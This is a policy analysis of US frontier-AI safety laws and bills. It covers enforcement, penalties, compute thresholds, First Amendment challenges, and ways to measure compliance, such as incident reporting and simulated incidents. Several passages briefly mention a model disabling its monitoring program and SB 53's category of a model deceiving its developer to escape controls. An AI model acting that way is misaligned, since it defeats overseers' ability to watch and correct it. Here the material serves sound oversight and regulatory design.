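Candidates and people close to them reported most of the suspected deepfake violations in 2026. A rival AI company could notice a missing public report, but not a skipped safety test or an accident on another company's internal systems. State frontier-AI laws therefore depend on companies reporting their own incidents and on employees exposing companies that fail to report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the laws also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, and developers must report those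 risks confidentially.

Self-reporting is least reliable when a company has something serious to hide, so the federal proposals add outside inspection. A House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have required large developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts also rely on these organizations. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use or release them.

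Auditors who depend on developers for their income have a reason to be lenient, though the risk of losing a licence may restrain them. Government evaluators don't have this conflict, but the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December, so some auditors may be at work before any federal statute requires them.

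People harmed by a model could also expose violations by suing. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Election deepfake laws show why the right to sue may not be enough. Goldberg points out that candidates usually need an injunction before the two sides have exchanged evidence, so they must either wait for proof or ask for an order without it. Someone suing an AI company for damages can wait for proof, but waiting helps only if the company has kept records of what the model did. A liability rule would work better alongside a duty to keep those records.

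### Staff and money

Most American deepfake laws assigned enforcement to agencies and prosecutors who already had other work, while South Korea's election commission has a large team that searches for violations.

SB 53 looks more like the American deepfake laws in this respect. Companies send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. Both offices have many other responsibilities. New York's dedicated office is a better design, though how well it works will depend largely on its budget and whom it can hire.

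The June House draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, that would pay for 200 people, a large team for a handful of companies, although CAISI would have other work too.

Goldberg's advice on enforcement carries over less well to frontier AI. He wants local prosecutors to be able to bring deepfake cases because they know local campaigns. That knowledge doesn't help a county prosecutor judge whether a developer has tested a model properly. One specialised agency would probably do better, as long as someone else can act if it refuses to.

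### Penalties compared with what a company could gain

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with Michigan's $250 fine for a first unlabelled advertisement. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which take in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $50 million by delaying a model for 30 days to finish a required report. It releases the model without waiting and publishes the report a month late. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be for the expected fine to exceed the $50 million saved, if the states counted the missing report as one violation.

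| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Chance of the maximum fine needed to outweigh $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Too small even if certain |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Too small even if certain |
| June 2026 House draft | $30 million, at $1 million a day | Too small even if certain |
| EU AI Act | $600 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover | About 1 in 12 |

The EU's fine is by far the strongest deterrent here because it grows with the company. A fixed maximum fine that seems large when legislators write it can soon become trivial in a fast-growing industry.

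A developer that breaks the law could be fined, and bad publicity could also lose it customers or government contracts. A power to block a release would be a stronger deterrent, because the company could not earn the money that made the violation worthwhile. All three bills in Congress include some version of this power. But a regulator might hesitate to block a popular product, so the power would work best alongside fines for smaller violations.

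### Definitions tied to a technique

Some deepfake laws apply only to one medium or tool, such as video in Texas and AI in Michigan, so they do not cover similar deceptions made another way.

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has the same weakness, because it measures the computing used to train a model rather than what the model can do. If a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train with current methods, a method that cuts this by two thirds would produce an equally capable model with about 0.67 × 10²⁶ operations. That model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53. Training methods have improved so quickly that some very capable models probably already fall below the threshold.

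A definition based on capabilities would avoid this problem but would be harder to apply, because someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law covered it. With a computing threshold, a developer at least knows in advance. A reasonable compromise is a threshold that a regulator can change. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belong in its strictest category. The Commission can revise that number or add a model below the threshold to the category. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make.

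SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold leaves another gap. Most of the law's duties would not apply to a company that raised billions from investors and trained a dangerous model but sold almost nothing.

### Start dates and deadlines

AB 2655, California's platform law, took effect eight weeks after the election legislators had in mind, even though they knew the election date. Nobody knows when a frontier model might cause serious harm, so legislators can't time a frontier-AI law to precede it, and any delay before the law takes effect is a risk.

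Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law on 1 March 2027, those parts would start on 1 September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, although the commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt models would start almost immediately.

Some delay is necessary because a regulator has to hire people and write standards before it can judge models. But a company can report a serious incident before those standards exist. A bill could require incident reports within weeks of becoming law and introduce testing and approval later.

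Slow enforcement does less damage under frontier-AI laws than under election deepfake laws in one respect. A report sent 15 days after an AI incident can still prevent another one if the developer repairs or withdraws the model, whereas a ruling on a deepfake after the election cannot change what voters have already seen. That remedy does not work for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

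### Compelled disclosure by AI companies

Free-speech challenges are the main legal risk that deepfake laws and frontier-AI laws share. Deepfake labeling requirements compel campaigns and satirists to speak, and frontier-AI laws compel companies to publish safety plans and risk assessments. Two cases about other California disclosure laws suggest how courts might treat such requirements.

The first case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, is separate from X's challenge to AB 2655. It concerned AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X could write its own definitions or report that it had none. The Ninth Circuit still applied strict scrutiny and held in September 2024 that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made X take a position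 on politically controversial questions. In February 2025 the state agreed to stop enforcing that part of the law, but a requirement to publish terms of service remained.

The other case is about AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also made claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

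In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data law. xAI had asked for strict scrutiny, but he treated the training-data summaries the law requires as commercial speech, which receives only intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a rule must directly advance a substantial public interest without burdening speech more than necessary. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI still came closest to winning on its free-speech claim.

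On appeal, California has argued that its data disclosure law requires the disclosure of facts that help consumers choose between products, which it calls "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed for itself and 28 scholars and civil society organisations, supports the state. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against government restrictions, also filed a brief. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large AI companies control information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws can help the public make informed decisions.

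On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn Bernal's decision. The court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

SB 53's public reports partly resemble the disclosures in both cases. A model's failure on 12 of 200 safety tests is a fact about a product, much like a summary of training data. A judgment that the risk of catastrophe is acceptable is closer to an opinion, and people disagree politically about whether AI poses such a risk at all. A developer could compare that judgment to the disclosures AB 587 required. California would answer that even this assessment describes a product the company sells, while X's views on hate speech did not. The state has a reasonable case, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling on AB 2013 could weaken it.

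Confidential incident reports are probably safer from legal challenge, because they resemble the accident reports regulators already require in other industries. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, so the trade-secret objection xAI has raised against AB 2013 would be weaker against SB 53.

Transparency requirements may be more exposed to free-speech challenges than a rule against releasing an unsafe model, even though they are often considered the mildest form of AI regulation. Legislators can limit the damage from a successful challenge by putting the requirements for test results, risk opinions and incident reports in separate provisions that can each operate alone. Part of AB 587 survived X's challenge because it could operate alone, but Judge Mendez found that no part of AB 2655 could.

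### Conflict with federal law

AB 2655 failed because of Section 230, a federal statute that was already 28 years old when California passed the law. No comparable federal statute shields AI developers from state safety duties, so state frontier-AI laws instead face a threat from federal action that has not yet succeeded.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. According to the order, a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026). The order also directed the commerce secretary to list "onerous" state laws, particularly those with disclosure requirements that may violate the First Amendment (JD Supra, *March 2026*).

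The start-up argument is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act because their main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The laws are similar enough that a company could probably use much of the same paperwork in both states.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do that, but it can also pressure state legislators. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for the list, but that threats to withhold federal broadband money influenced Virginia lawmakers' decision to hold back on AI bills.

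The June House draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws would require support from both parties. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 looks safer than it did in June, though a later bill could threaten it again.

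### Should states wait or write better laws?

Some opponents of early state AI laws treat the deepfake cases as a warning. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026) excerpts an article by The Persuasion Lab that calls the California rulings "a rout for the state". The institute represented Christopher Kohls in those cases, so it was promoting its own victory.

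The description is fair for California, but "almost every" is wrong for election deepfake laws in general. Thirty-one states had such laws by July 2026, and courts have ruled against the laws of only three on free-speech grounds. A stronger argument for waiting is that the surviving laws do not seem to have accomplished much either. Voters would probably have lost little in 2024 if most states had waited to see which designs worked.

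The argument for waiting for evidence before legislating is less convincing for frontier AI. A misleading advertisement can do real harm, but a failure by a highly capable model could injure many people, and a state that waits may get its evidence only from such a disaster.

Debevoise's *The Federal AI Moratorium is DOA; What's Next for State AI Regulation?* (2025) describes states already taking a middle course. By July 2025, comprehensive laws such as Colorado's were in retreat, while narrower laws aimed at particular problems were gaining support. SB 53 fits this trend because it applies to few companies and focuses on catastrophic risks.

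Goldberg argues for better-drafted deepfake laws. Supporters of frontier-AI laws make related arguments, though mostly without relying on the deepfake cases. The American Enterprise Institute favours starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, also wants civil penalties and emergency powers. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Celeste Maloy, the Act's Republican sponsor, also wants states to be able to set their own safeguards.

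The record of deepfake laws is a clearer argument for drafting frontier-AI laws better than for waiting to pass them. The deepfake laws suffered their worst defeats because they restricted political speech and failed to account for Section 230. A duty to test AI models can avoid both problems.

The case for giving regulators more money is less certain. South Korea's many deletion requests are not evidence that voters saw fewer deceptive deepfakes, and a well-funded AI regulator could likewise carry out many inspections without making models safer. Still, a regulator without specialist staff would have to rely almost entirely on what the companies told it.

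## How to tell whether a frontier-AI law is working

A lack of reported violations does not show that a frontier-AI law is working, because it could mean that everyone obeys the law or that nobody enforces it. Legislators can make it easier to tell which by deciding, before the law takes effect, what officials will measure and publish. The election deepfake laws mostly lacked such a plan, and AB 2655's author dropped its requirement to keep records for researchers.

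### Why a zero is ambiguous

The number of complaints an agency can expect is the number of violations, times the chance that someone detects each one, times the chance that this person complains. The same number of complaints can therefore come from a few violations that are usually detected and reported, or from many that rarely are.

| | Few violations | Many violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 2 | 500 |
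| Chance that someone detects each one | 50% | 2% |
| Chance that this person complains | 50% | 5% |
| Expected complaints | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agency has a 56% chance of receiving no complaints in the first case and a 61% chance in the second. If it receives none, it therefore learns almost nothing about which case it is in, even though the second has 250 times as many violations.

A lack of prosecutions is also weak evidence when a law covers few incidents. If each covered incident has a chance *p* of leading to a prosecution, the chance that ten incidents lead to none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten incidents without a prosecution therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of *p* above about 26%. Prosecutors could have that record even if they typically charge a quarter of offenders.

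With only three covered incidents, roughly the number among the eight well-known cases of 2024, the limit rises to 63%. Lowering it to 3% would take about 100 incidents. These figures assume that the decisions are independent. If one prosecutor has a policy of ignoring such cases, ten incidents provide little more evidence than one.

### New York City's hiring law

A count of zero is even harder to interpret when outsiders cannot tell whom a law covers. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

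Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether job applicants could find employers' audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students trained to search as an applicant would examined 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The 95% of employers without a published audit may not all have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and have different duties, and an outsider cannot see how much weight either gives it. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, consider its tool exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding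 a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation.

If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, including the 18 that published audits, then 90% of covered employers published one, but if it covered 200, the share was 9%.

The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs because of the law. The law had an effect on this company, but the students could not have told it apart from a company that was disobeying the law.

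The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the most-selected group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common warning level in discrimination cases. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a bad result may prefer risking a city fine to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

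Later researchers found more audits. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and by early November 2024 had found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city kept no public collection, and some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, erasing the old results. One report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

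New York State's comptroller then audited the city agency that enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

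These figures are rough estimates of the chances of detection and complaint. The agency's reviewers caught about one problem in 17, and if real callers fared no better than the auditors, three quarters of phone complaints had no effect. The agency would therefore have recorded few violations even if many employers broke the law. The test calls were also an easy way to discover this without waiting for a real complaint.

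### What a register of covered companies makes possible

Data brokers are companies that sell personal information about people who are not their customers. California's rules for them are easier to evaluate because brokers must register with the state. In *Privacy Without Remedy*, Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) checked the websites of all 522 registered brokers before and after 1 July 2025, the deadline for publishing how many privacy requests they had received. After the deadline, 9% published all the required figures and 45% published none.

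Here, unlike in New York, the researchers knew that each broker they checked was covered, so they could count a missing figure as a violation. They could not see brokers that had never registered. Reporting rose significantly after the deadline, which suggests the law had some effect, but the study had no comparison group to rule out that some of the rise could have happened anyway. The law sets a fine of $200 a day for failing to register but none for failing to publish the figures, which probably helps explain the poor result.

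The state's registry data had a serious flaw because the agency's system replaced blank figures with zeros, so a broker that had received no requests looked the same as one that had not answered. The next year's registry should have matched the figures brokers had published on their websites, but the two were identical for only 27 of the 457 brokers that the researchers could compare.

Other researchers tested the brokers directly. Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, requested personal data from all 543 brokers then registered and found "rampant non-compliance". *Let My Data Go* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers used invented identities to ask every registered broker to delete their data and stop selling it. Testers who send the requests themselves know how many proper responses they should receive,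 so they don't have to guess how many violations go unreported.

### What legislators can put in a law

The simplest way to make a law easier to evaluate is to measure conduct before the law takes effect. Researchers had no reliable count of realistic, deceptive deepfakes from before most of the state laws, so they could not say whether the number fell. In the months before an AI law takes effect, a regulator could record how often companies test models, how long the tests take and how many incidents staff report internally. The regulator would have to start before companies begin preparing for the law, or the baseline would include some of the law's effect.

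Legislators should also name the outcome the law is meant to change. In SB 53's findings, the legislature states that it intends "to create more transparency". By that standard, the law could succeed without making any model safer. A more useful aim would be specific enough for people to tell if the law had failed, such as halving the time it takes to fix known security weaknesses.

Disclosures are much easier to use if every company publishes them in the same machine-readable format. Meta's ad data was a poor example because it left out AI labels. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard format, a central public collection and a rule against overwriting old versions. For AI models, each entry could give the model's version, the test, who ran it, the date and the result, and any missing information should be left blank.

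Complaint logs should be public too. In Michigan, the number of complaints about undisclosed AI became known because a news site asked for it. A log could list the date of each complaint, the provision involved, each official step and the result, omitting names where necessary. It should include dismissed complaints, because many weak complaints suggest a different problem than no complaints at all.

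If a duty applies to some companies six months before others, evaluators can use the later group as a comparison and measure how much each group changes in that time. The fixed-effects study of campaign content relied on this kind of variation between states, but had very little of it for federal candidates. California's frontier-AI law took effect a year before New York's, but the two cover much the same companies, so they don't provide a good comparison group either. A regulator could instead choose at random which new models receive an outside inspection first, although with so few models, evaluators could detect only a large effect.

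Finally, a review clause can require someone to examine the evidence by a fixed date, and a sunset clause ends the law unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators to look at the results. But it is risky for a law against rare disasters, because several years without one could persuade legislators that the law is no longer needed. A review with named measures and its own budget would be safer.

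### Harms that are too rare to count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody can evaluate such a law by waiting to see whether catastrophes become less common.

Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. That is a huge benefit, but ten years without a catastrophe are only about 1.1 times as likely with the law (about 90%) as without it (about 82%). It would take about 148 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 2% with 95% confidence, and the technology would have changed completely long before then.

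Evaluators therefore have to rely on intermediate measures, which track steps that should lead to safety. They could measure whether companies find dangerous abilities before release, whether outsiders can steal a model, and whether staff can shut one down quickly. These measures are useful only if the steps reduce the risk, which is uncertain for a new technology. For example, a company could do very well on a test that has little to do with how a disaster would happen.

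### An example: a duty to report incidents

A law might require developers to report near misses as well as incidents that injure someone. A near miss might be a model that disables a monitoring program before staff stop it. If one company's staff record 12 near misses in the year before the law and 24 in the year after, the increase alone could mean that the models have become twice as dangerous or that staff have become twice as good at noticing near misses.

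Inspectors could tell the two apart by planting simulated incidents without warning the staff. Suppose they plant 20 each year, and staff report 6 a year before the law and 15 a year after it.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses recorded | 12 | 24 |
| Simulated incidents that staff report | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Estimated real near misses | 12 ÷ 0.30 = 40 | 24 ÷ 0.75 = 32 |

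On these figures, reports doubled while near misses probably fell by a fifth. The rise in detection is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in near misses is much less certain, because with only 20 simulations a year, the true number could be anywhere from about 23 to 82 before the law and from 27 to 45 after it. The method also assumes that real incidents are as easy to notice as simulated ones.

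A company could improve on each of the obvious measures without becoming safer.

| Measure | Encouraging change | How to produce it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated incidents that staff report | Rises | Teach staff to recognise the simulations |
| Time from discovery to report | Falls | Avoid recording that anyone has discovered the incident |
| Near misses reported | Rises at first | Send in many trivial reports |
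| Reports followed by a repair | Rises | Block the exact case and leave the underlying weakness |
| Repeat incidents | Fall | Describe each one as a new kind |

Wright and colleagues cite research showing that measurements become less reliable as more decisions depend on them. Regulators can make cheating harder by changing the simulations each year and comparing company reports with those from employees and customers. The best check is probably to test the repairs. If a company claims to have stopped a model from disabling its monitoring, inspectors can test the model on several variations that the company has not seen. This measures safety better than counting reports, but it requires inspectors who have access to the model and the skill to test it.

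### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies to disclose

The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, the final version of which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The text of SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The RAISE column uses MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* for what companies publish, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* for registration and the state's reports. The Fisher Phillips source seems to describe the December 2025 version of the Act.

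| Information | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it | Large developers publish it |
| Report on each new model | Public | Public |
| Individual incidents | Confidential report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Summary for the whole industry | Yearly report with anonymised incident totals, from 2027 | Yearly report on AI safety risks |
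| Register of covered companies | None | Developers register with the state |

New York's register could avoid part of the problem researchers had with Local Law 144. In California, someone who finds no report on a new model may not be able to tell whether the developer broke the law or used too little computing power to train the model for the law to apply. The legislature seems to have anticipated this. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. But the review covers only the definitions, not whether the law has made companies safer.

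The public reports required by SB 53 will be hard to compare. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to a California Assembly analysis. Redactions will make comparison even harder. But companies must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator with legal powers could check it later.

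A company can also meet the duty to publish a framework while weakening what the framework promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. In the eight revisions that came with a changelog or announcement, readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from the company's account. For about half of these changes, the company named the general kind of commitment but not what had changed. Across twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

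An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework defined one danger level partly by AI research speeding up, for instance to twice its 2020–2024 rate. A later version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its danger levels.

SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its safety framework, but not to list them. Readers could not fully identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. This is too little data to show that the law made any difference. AI models did much of the coding, and no human apart from Zhu checked it independently. A company may also weaken a promise without reducing safety, for example by dropping a test that no longer works. The comparison was possible only because Zhu collected old versions of the frameworks from companies and web archives. Such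 checks would be much easier if companies listed every material change and whether it made a promise stronger or weaker, as Zhu proposes.

Incident reports will be harder for outsiders to evaluate because California exempts them from its public records law and, according to CalMatters (2025), will anonymise its yearly summary. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, since a public admission could help someone sue them, as with New York's bias audits. But it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether a company reported what it should have. The state could allow some outside checking by letting independent researchers examine the reports under a duty of secrecy.

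The definition of an incident is a bigger problem. Three of the four kinds that SB 53 covers require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model. Companies do not have to report a theft under that heading if it leads to no death or injury. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most near misses would therefore stay out of the figures even if every company obeyed the law.

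California's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027. A total of zero could mean that no serious incident happened, that companies missed or concealed one, or that one happened but did not meet the law's definition. The state could make the total more informative by publishing how many reports it received and rejected, and by testing whether companies detect simulated incidents.
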